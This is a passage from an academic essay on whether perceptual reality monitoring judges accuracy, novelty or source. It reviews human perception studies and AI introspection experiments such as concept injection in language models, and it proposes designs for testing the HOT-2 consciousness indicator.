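where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. This is 93% when $d$ is 3 and 69% when $d$ is 1. A signal that stands out from the noise is therefore evidence that something is there and that the person's report will be right.

When a person only has to say whether a light is present, judging the representation's accuracy is almost the same as judging its source, because "there is a light" is true if a light caused the activity and false if noise did. The two judgments can differ when the person also has to say what the thing is or what it is like, because a real object can cause the activity and still be misjudged.

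### Illusions and labels

According to Phillips and Brown, Lau thinks that people have to actively inhibit the tendency to believe a stubborn illusion. But the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion does not rule out a monitor of accuracy, because the monitor might lack access to what the person knows about the lines.

Another defence of accuracy is that the mistake does little harm. Peters, in *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, argues that tagging a slightly wrong representation as real can do much less harm than hesitating, while other false positives could be catastrophic. Peters is discussing how the monitor chooses among competing representations, but the point also applies to illusions. Someone who accepts the Müller-Lyer figure sees two lines in the right place with slightly wrong lengths. Rejecting it would leave them seeing no lines at all.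 A monitor of accuracy that took the consequences of mistakes into account should therefore accept the figure. This defence is less convincing for the coat, because seeing a person who isn't there can be harmful.

Experience can also become clearer without becoming more accurate. Michel cites experiments in which people reported clearer vision and more confidence, but were no more accurate, when their visual neurons happened to be more excitable just before a stimulus. Rahnev and colleagues (2012) found that injecting noise into the visual cortex lowered accuracy but raised confidence. Michel attributes both results to a monitor that fails to adjust for the extra activity. These results show that the monitor can misestimate accuracy, but a monitor of source would make the same mistakes if it underestimated the noise.

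People also tend to be overconfident about what they see at the edge of vision. Phillips and Brown offer two interpretations of Lau's discussion of this. On the first, peripheral experience is sparse, and people wrongly judge it to be rich. On the second, the monitor applies a looser standard to peripheral vision, so the experience really is rich but its details are unreliable. If the standard is looser, people are routinely conscious of representations that a good failure predictor would reject.

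In the hollow-mask illusion, the conscious representation may even be less accurate than an unconscious one. People see the inside of a mask as an ordinary face that bulges towards them. Yet people asked to flick targets on the mask aimed at the targets' real positions (Króliczak et al., 2006). If separate representations guide seeing and flicking, a monitor that selects for accuracy has selected the less accurate one. However, researchers dispute whether vision for action and conscious vision use separate representations.

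Blindsight suggests that accuracy is not enough for consciousness either. Phillips and Brown describe an experiment in which Persaud and Cowey (2008) asked a patient, GY, to give the opposite of the right answer about stimuli in his blind field. GY gave the right answer more often than chance, so his visual system had accurate information that he could not use as instructed. Phillips and Brown doubt that this result rules out faint awareness.

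The coat raises a different problem, because the perceptual representation may be accurate. A person may represent the coat's outline, colour and height correctly and still misclassify it. Similarly, a classifier may extract good features from the half-hidden cat, but its final layer may still label them "dog". Failure prediction tests whether the label is correct, so a wrong label does not show that the features were bad.

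Phillips and Brown point out that Lau leaves it unclear what the monitor tags. It could be the activity of single neurons, the whole perceptual hierarchy, or anything in between. If it tags outlines and colours, the coat is perceived accurately and then misjudged, so a monitor of accuracy and a monitor of source should both accept the perception. The two monitors would still give different results for the Müller-Lyer lines, because the mistaken lengths are part of how the lines look.

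A fair test therefore has to compare the content of an internal representation with the world. For the half-hidden cat, an engineer could estimate the animal's size and position from the network's features and check those estimates against the scene, instead of marking the label "dog" wrong.

### When noise looks unlike a stimulus

Novelty detection has a practical advantage, because the monitor does not need to learn from cases where the truth is known. If noise produces patterns of activity that real stimuli never do, a monitor could learn what perceptual activity normally looks like and reject the rest. For example, a real face should activate neurons that respond to edges and skin colour as well as those that respond to faces. If only the face neurons fire, the activity may be noise.

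Recordings from one patient offer some support, because spontaneous bursts of activity could match the response to a face but did not last. In *Comparing stimulus-evoked and spontaneous response of the face-selective multi-units* (2021), Schwartz, Rozier and colleagues recorded two clusters of face-selective neurons in a 26-year-old woman with epilepsy. They ranked 140 periods of activity by firing rate, 70 from when she was looking at faces and 70 from when she was resting with her eyes closed. When the periods lasted 20 milliseconds or less, some of the resting ones were in the top 5%, but when they lasted 200 milliseconds or more, none of the resting ones was in the top 35%.

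A monitor that examined 20 milliseconds of this activity would sometimes mistake noise for a face, while one that examined 200 milliseconds would do so much less often. Closed eyes probably don't explain the whole difference. The two clusters exceeded 100 spikes a second 0% and 0.1% of the time while the woman was waiting for the next picture, compared with 4.1% and 5.5% while she was looking at faces. Schwartz and colleagues measured only two clusters, so their results do not show whether noise produces distinctive patterns across many neurons.

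Blindsight also fits this account. If an injury weakens visual signals, a light may produce less activity than it ever did before. A monitor that still uses standards from before the injury would classify that activity as unusual and reject it. This would be correct as a judgement of novelty but wrong as a judgement of accuracy or source. The explanation assumes that the monitor does not adapt to the injury, but so does Michel's explanation, which relies on an outdated estimate of noise.

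A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as normal. Spontaneous activity never stops, so a detector trained on all activity in the visual system would treat it as familiar. To flag it as noise, the detector would have to learn only from activity that the outside world caused, and something would first have to select that activity. Image classifiers avoid this problem because every training example is a picture. A brain might make a rough selection by learning mainly while the eyes are open and moving, but it would then already be using evidence about where the activity came from.

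### New animals and convincing hallucinations

A reality monitor should not distrust an input just because it is new. People can consciously see a pangolin the first time they encounter one, and a monitor that hid new animals from them would be dangerous. A test for unusual internal states might do better, but the result would depend on the stage of processing, because a pangolin has ordinary edges and colours but combines them in an unusual way.

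The feelings of familiarity and reality may nevertheless share a cue, ease of processing. Teng suggests that the brain treats easy processing as a sign of perception, and ease also affects familiarity. Whittlesea and colleagues (1990) showed people a list of words and then a test word partly hidden by visual noise. With less noise, people read the test word faster and were more likely to find it familiar, even if it was new.

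Derealization, a condition in which the surroundings seem unreal, suggests that the two feelings are still different. People with the condition tend to process information slowly, and some describe objects as unfamiliar. But Guralnik and colleagues found that people with derealization could reliably identify faces, and one patient described "a world I recognise but don't feel". So people can recognise things accurately even when their feeling of reality is weak. They are presumably still conscious of what they see, so the feeling that Teng explains may not be the property that PRM has to explain.

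Convincing hallucinations are a problem for any test that looks for unusual states. Ellson (1941) paired a faint tone with a light until many participants reported hearing the tone when only the light appeared. Powers and colleagues (2017) produced the same effect with a checkerboard and found activity in brain regions associated with hearing the tone. Teng argues that the repeated pairing made the imagined tone more detailed and easier to produce, and so more like the real one. That resemblance would also have made the imagined tone harder for a detector of unusual states to catch.

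Unusual activity can also reach consciousness. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* (2020) reports that electrically stimulating face-selective areas, particularly in the right hemisphere, led patients to describe distorted faces. The stimulation presumably produced activity that no ordinary face does. If the monitor simply rejected unusual activity, the faces should have faded instead of becoming distorted.

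If a hallucination puts the visual system into exactly the same state as a real face, no score computed from that state alone can separate them, so any such score has an AUROC of 50%. Existing failure predictors have the same limit. If a network somehow had the features of a clear cat without receiving a picture, its MSP would still be 0.95. Accuracy may be the right standard for trust, but a monitor needs information from outside the state to meet it.

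### Several cues at once

PRM's monitor can combine several cues, which makes some of these objections less serious. In a 2017 interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Jon Simons credited Marcia Johnson with the idea that experiences carry no tag marking them as real or imagined, so people have to judge an experience's source from its features. Expectations also matter, since participants reported fewer imaginary tones when Ellson told them that some tones might be missing.

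A signal's behavior can also indicate its source when the object is ordinary. Researchers can use a contact lens with a tiny projector to keep a picture at the same place on the retina however the eye moves. The picture usually fades from view, even though it is real. According to Michel, the monitor discards the signal because external objects do not usually follow the eyes.

In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc disappears when people look at it against a rotating grid of blue crosses. New and Scholl propose that it disappears because it behaves like a blind spot or the shadow of a blood vessel in the eye. If they are right, the monitor rejects the disc because it resembles a known kind of internal signal, whereas a novelty detector rejects inputs that don't resemble earlier ones.

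A confidence score or a novelty score could therefore be one input to a reality monitor without being a reality monitor itself. But a monitor that combines such cues could be using them to estimate either a representation's accuracy or its source.

The choice may rarely matter in practice, because a state's source usually indicates whether it is accurate. Suppose the world causes 95% of the states that reach the monitor, and the rest are internally generated. In good light, 98% of the externally caused states are accurate, compared with 2% of the internally generated ones. A perfect monitor of accuracy and a perfect monitor of source would then agree on about 98% of states. If dim light reduced the accuracy of externally caused states to 60%, the two monitors would agree on only about 62%.

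These figures are invented, but they suggest why writers on PRM can move between the two standards without noticing. They also suggest that a system which learns mostly in good light would gain little by tracking one rather than the other. But this does not favour either machine-learning task, because most of what people see is also familiar.

### A ranking, and what would change it

Neither Michel nor Teng ranks the two tasks, so this ranking is an inference from the cases above. If trusting a representation means believing what it represents, failure prediction comes closest, provided it covers internally generated states as well as real inputs and tests the representation's own content instead of the final label. Detecting unusual internal states comes second, because a state's typicality is often evidence of its accuracy or source but is not the same as either. Detecting unusual inputs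 comes last, because it would reject the pangolin and has no relevant input to examine in a hallucination.

If PRM's monitor judges accuracy, its task is failure prediction extended in this way. Failure prediction also comes closer than novelty detection if the monitor separates perception from imagination. Someone who vividly imagines a dog in an empty garden may form a typical dog representation, which novelty detection could miss. A perfect monitor of accuracy would reject it because there is no dog in the garden.

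Novelty detection could come closer than failure prediction if the monitor only has to separate noise from stimulation, as in Phillips and Brown's description of Lau's theory. The monitor should then accept illusions and misreadings, because the world causes them. Suppose that the world causes 900 of every 1,000 states, 100 of them inaccurate, and noise causes the other 100, all inaccurate. A perfect monitor of accuracy would make 100 mistakes, because it would reject the inaccurate states that the world caused. A detector of unusual states that caught 80 of the noisy states and wrongly rejected 5% of the 900 caused by the world would make 65 mistakes. If it caught only 30 of the noisy states, it would make 115. Which task comes closer therefore depends on how often noise looks like perception, and recordings from two clusters of neurons are not enough to tell.

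## What does the divergence mean for tests of AI systems?

Showing that an AI system monitors its own reliability is weak evidence about HOT-2 unless we know what the monitor can distinguish. Researchers have mostly tested whether systems can predict their own errors. One study measured how well language models report the strength of their beliefs. Only experiments that insert activity into a model come close to testing source discrimination. A system could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

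### Asking a language model how sure it is

One simple test is to ask a language model a question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model tended to give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. But it could have done this without monitoring anything internal. Questions about obscure treaties are hard for almost everyone, so a model could predict its errors on them as an outsider would.

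One proposed test of HOT-2 is meant to rule this out by checking for introspective confidence calibration, meaning confidence that is accurate because it draws on the model's own internal states. Researchers would change what the model is good at, without telling it, and check whether its confidence changes to match. Suppose a model answers 80% of chemistry questions and 40% of history questions correctly, and further training reverses these figures. A model that judges only how hard a topic looks would remain more confident about chemistry, while one that draws on its own states should become more confident about history. The training needs to improve some topics and worsen others, because a model that got worse at everything could pass by lowering all its confidence ratings. Passing would still not be conclusive, because the extra training might teach the model a rule about which topics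 it knows.

There is some evidence that models have this kind of access to themselves. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that language models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same information did. However, predicting an answer is different from judging whether it is right.

Introspective confidence calibration would still test accuracy. Every question comes from the user, so a perfect source discriminator would accept them all. Many of the usual questions also depend on memory and reasoning, whereas HOT-2 is about perceptual representations.

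### An agent without its self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built a monitor into a small artificial agent and then removed it. The agent moves around a grid, receives one of two noisy cues, and goes to one of two zones to show which cue it was. It stores the cue in a part of its network called the workspace. Another part, the self-model, receives information about the workspace, the agent's memory and its intended action. A confidence output takes input only from the self-model. On half the trials, the agent can bet on its answer, winning a point if right and losing one if wrong.

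Phua trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's answers were right, which is failure prediction. Across 20 trained agents, average accuracy was 88.5% and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 92%. When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, accuracy was 88.2% but AUROC fell to 50%. Phua compares this result to blindsight.

Much of the drop follows from the agent's architecture. The self-model is the only input to the confidence output, so without it confidence stays close to 0.54, and a constant score always has an AUROC of 50%. The comparison with blindsight is also loose. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, so the damaged agent would bet on nearly every trial, whereas people with blindsight typically say that they are guessing. A more informative control kept the self-model and switched off the workspace. AUROC again fell to about 50%, so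 the confidence score depends on what the workspace contains.

A real cue appears on every trial, so the agent never has to distinguish a cue from noise alone. In another experiment, Phua injected noise directly into the workspace, a disturbance that a reality monitor should detect. Agents with a workspace but no self-model fell to 75% accuracy when the noise was about 4% as large as the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% when the noise was half as large as the signal. But these agents were also robust with the self-model switched off, so the self-model does not explain the difference. Phua did not measure whether the agents' confidence fell under noise.

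The results for unfamiliar conditions also give no reason to treat failure prediction as a general ability to judge reliability. Agents that scored higher on Phua's markers, which included the AUROC of their confidence, tended to lose more accuracy when conditions changed. This is hard to interpret because AUROC was about 50% for every agent without a self-model, so it mainly shows which agents had one. The comparison also does not show whether confidence would still identify errors under the new conditions, which someone relying on the monitor would need to know.

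### Reporting the strength of a belief

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested HOT-3, the indicator concerned with beliefs, on two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They define a belief as a concept that a model represents while working out its answer. For example, a model that reads "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York" may represent both Paris and New York.

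To measure the strength of each belief, the researchers copied the model's internal state at many layers and positions into a separate prompt that asked for a description of it. They then checked whether each description mentioned Paris or New York.

Strengthening whichever belief the model had not chosen moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction 66.7% to 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is an easier test to pass than changing the final answer.

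The researchers then tested whether the models could report the strength of their beliefs. Each model received 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly it had represented one of the answers. They did not explain the labels, but asked the model to label new questions in the same way. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, where guessing would give 33%. Llama had both the best results, on factual questions, and the worst, on sentences with ambiguous pronouns.

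To check that the labels depended on more than the wording, the researchers injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled its belief in that answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%.

This test measures the strength of a belief, not its accuracy, familiarity or source. A model that strongly represents New York as the capital of France should label that belief "high", even though it is false. A source monitor should have flagged the injected belief, because the text had not caused it. But the model's task was only to report strength, so a higher label was correct. If the model judged what is real by strength alone, it could make the same mistake as Dijkstra and Fleming's participants, who were more likely to judge stripes real when they had imagined them vividly.

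The study also leaves part of HOT-3 untested. It shows that beliefs influence answers and that models can report the strength of some beliefs, but HOT-3 also requires the monitor's output to change what the system believes. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that how models might use monitoring this way still needs study.

### Injecting concepts

In concept injection, researchers insert activity into a language model and ask the model whether it notices. This comes closer to a test of source, because the researchers know which activity did not come from the text. Lindsey (2026) tested the method on models made by Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To isolate the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference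 to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of injections at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and write coherently. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

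With these rates, a successful report is strong evidence of an injection, but a failure to report one is only weak evidence that there was none. If half of all trials contain an injection, a failure to report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. Treated as a two-valued score, these reports would have an AUROC of 60%.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Godet found that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards yes both on questions about the injection and on unrelated ones. The model still did better than chance on a task that did not require a yes or no answer.

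Two of Lindsey's other experiments tested more directly whether a model can tell where content came from. In one, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to report its "thoughts" or to repeat the sentence. Every model did substantially better than chance. In the other, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it afterwards, Opus 4.1 could say the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, it could accept the word as intentional. The model seems to judge whether it produced a word partly by checking whether the word fits its earlier activity, so an injected concept can mislead it about where the word came from.

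### Source or strangeness?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. The model detected about 39% of them across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. Soon after an injection, many small components of the network respond, each to a change in a particular direction. Together they suppress a second group of components that normally promote the answer "no".

When the researchers restored that second group to its normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a concept, then measured how often it could name the injected concept. That rate fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model can therefore have access to an injected concept without detecting the injection.

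The low detection rates are partly due to how models answer. Removing the activity pattern behind Gemma's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% for weaker injections, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained pattern raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Rivera and Africa retrained a model to detect 95.5% of injections of new concepts, also with no false alarms. Gemma's base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Reports can therefore understate or overstate what a system detects, a problem also known from blindsight research.

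It is unclear whether these models detect the source of the activity or just its strangeness. The researchers call the mechanism an anomaly detector. Its main "no" component becomes less active when an injection pushes the network in either of two opposite directions, as expected of a detector of unusual states. An injected thought about bread is also usually out of place in the conversation, so its source and strangeness vary together. Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that some, but not all, of the effect arises because the injection makes the text itself seem unusual to the model.

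But the model does not simply react to anything strange. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 of 100 random patterns, even when they were much stronger than the usual concept injections.

The table compares what the experiments tested.

| Experiment | What the system had to tell apart | Result | Closest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phua | right and wrong answers | AUROC of 92%, or 50% without the self-model | accuracy |
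| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | weak, medium and strong beliefs | 34% to 54% correct, with 33% by guessing | strength |
| Lindsey, Opus 4.1 | trials with and without an injection | about 20% detected and named, no false alarms in 100 trials | source or strangeness |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma | trials with and without an injection | about 39% detected, no false alarms | source or strangeness |

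### What counts as evidence for HOT-2?

Whether an AUROC of 92% is evidence of a good reliability monitor depends on which cases the monitor separated. GRAM, for example, was good at detecting novel images but useless for finding errors. Phua's agents scored high on detecting errors, but nobody tested whether their confidence could identify novel inputs or internally generated activity.

The divergence matters less when studying people, because accuracy, familiarity and source usually go together in what they perceive. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, argues that the link between an indicator and consciousness in living things may not hold in AI systems. Applying the indicator to AI therefore requires an extra assumption about what carries over. Similarly, even if confidence and reality monitoring share mechanisms in people,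 a machine could have one without the other.

One response is that HOT-2 is underspecified. This seems right, since Butlin and colleagues' own explanations of the monitor mention both accuracy and source. It also affects how much a successful test should change our minds. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues use indicators to inform credences, or degrees of belief, about whether a system is conscious. Koch expresses this using Bayes' rule, where $C$ means that the system is conscious and $I$ that it shows the indicator:

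$$\frac{P(C \mid I)}{P(\neg C \mid I)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(I \mid C)}{P(I \mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose someone initially gives a system a 10% chance of being conscious, and it passes a failure-prediction test. They think a non-conscious system would pass 20% of the time. If HOT-2 is about accuracy, they expect a conscious system to pass 60% of the time, but if it is about source, they expect consciousness to make no difference to the pass rate. If they are certain that HOT-2 is about accuracy, the result should raise their credence that the system is conscious to 25%. If they think there is a 40% chance that HOT-2 is about accuracy, it should rise to about 17%.

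These numbers are invented. As Koch points out, there is no group of AI systems already known to be conscious or not conscious, so researchers cannot yet test whether the probabilities they assign are calibrated. The example shows only that uncertainty about what HOT-2 means should weaken the effect of a test result.

A monitor could also meet HOT-2 by combining several signals. This fits PRM, in which the monitor draws on many cues, and systems that combine two scores sometimes work better than either score alone. But combining signals helps identify a representation's source only if at least one of them carries information about it, and MSP and feature distances may not. A good score on a mixture of errors and novel inputs would therefore not show that a combined monitor meets HOT-2.

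The strictest response asks too much of HOT-2. It counts neither failure prediction nor novelty detection as evidence unless the system also discriminates sources and uses the result to form beliefs. These are reasonable requirements for PRM as a whole, but the effect on belief already belongs to HOT-3, so including it in HOT-2 would count it twice. Indicators are also meant to provide partial evidence. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* argues that no indicator is sufficient alone and that the absence of one controversial indicator is not decisive disproof.

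A failure predictor can provide some evidence for HOT-2, either because HOT-2 may be about accuracy or because the predictor may track noise that a source monitor would also use. Novelty detection generally provides less evidence. Success at source discrimination would be the strongest evidence, provided the test rules out the possibility that the system succeeded by detecting strangeness.

### A proposed test

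A better test would vary accuracy, familiarity and source independently within one system. None of the experiments above includes such a test, so the designs below are proposals.

Researchers could start by testing whether a language model detects where a concept came from or how strange it is in context. They would inject the concept of bread while the model reads about either a bakery or an insurance policy. For comparison, they would also have it read versions of both texts that mention bread, without any injection. A mechanism that tracks source should flag both injections and neither mention. A mechanism that detects strangeness should flag bread in the insurance text, whether injected or mentioned, but not in the bakery text. The injected activity would need to be as strong as the activity that the word itself produces.

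Testing accuracy as well would require a system that represents a scene researchers can check. This could be a robot whose camera faces a sofa with a cushion on it. In half the trials, a visible cat causes activity in the robot's vision network. In the other half, no cat is visible, though one may be hidden behind the cushion, and researchers replay activity from an earlier picture of a cat into the network's later layers.

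| Cause | State of the later layers | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | typical | cat in ordinary light, represented as a cat | half-hidden cat, represented as a dog |
| Camera | unusual | cat in green light, represented as a cat | cat in green light, represented as a dog |
| Replay | typical | ordinary cat activity, with a cat behind the cushion | ordinary cat activity, with no cat there |
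| Replay | unusual | distorted cat activity, with a cat behind the cushion | distorted cat activity, with no cat there |

With the same number of trials for each of the eight combinations of source, accuracy and typicality, researchers could calculate three AUROCs from one set of monitor scores. A perfect source monitor would have an AUROC of 100% for separating camera trials from replays, and 50% for separating accurate from inaccurate trials and typical from unusual ones. A perfect accuracy monitor would have an AUROC of 100% for accuracy and 50% for the other two.

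The robot would need another sense, such as a heat sensor, to judge accuracy on replay trials. The vision network is in the same state whether or not a cat is behind the cushion, so a monitor that reads only that network would have an AUROC for accuracy of at most 87.5%.

A novelty detector might also flag a replay, because the early layers would respond to an apparently empty sofa while the later layers represented a cat. The robot should therefore routinely use the same later layers to imagine things, perhaps when planning, so that this kind of mismatch is familiar. Imagining would also give those layers a second source of activity, as HOT-1 requires.

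Researchers should test the monitor on kinds of replay it was not trained on, because it might have learned to recognise only one particular intervention. They should read its score directly from the network as well as ask the robot, since the experiments on Gemma show that training can suppress reports.

Finally, researchers could test whether the monitor affects what the robot believes. With a cat in plain view, they would force the monitor's output to "internally generated" without changing the robot's representation of the cat. If the robot then tried to put a box where the cat was sitting, the monitor would be influencing what the robot treats as real. If the robot still avoided the cat, the monitor might be detecting the representation's source correctly without affecting belief as HOT-3 requires.
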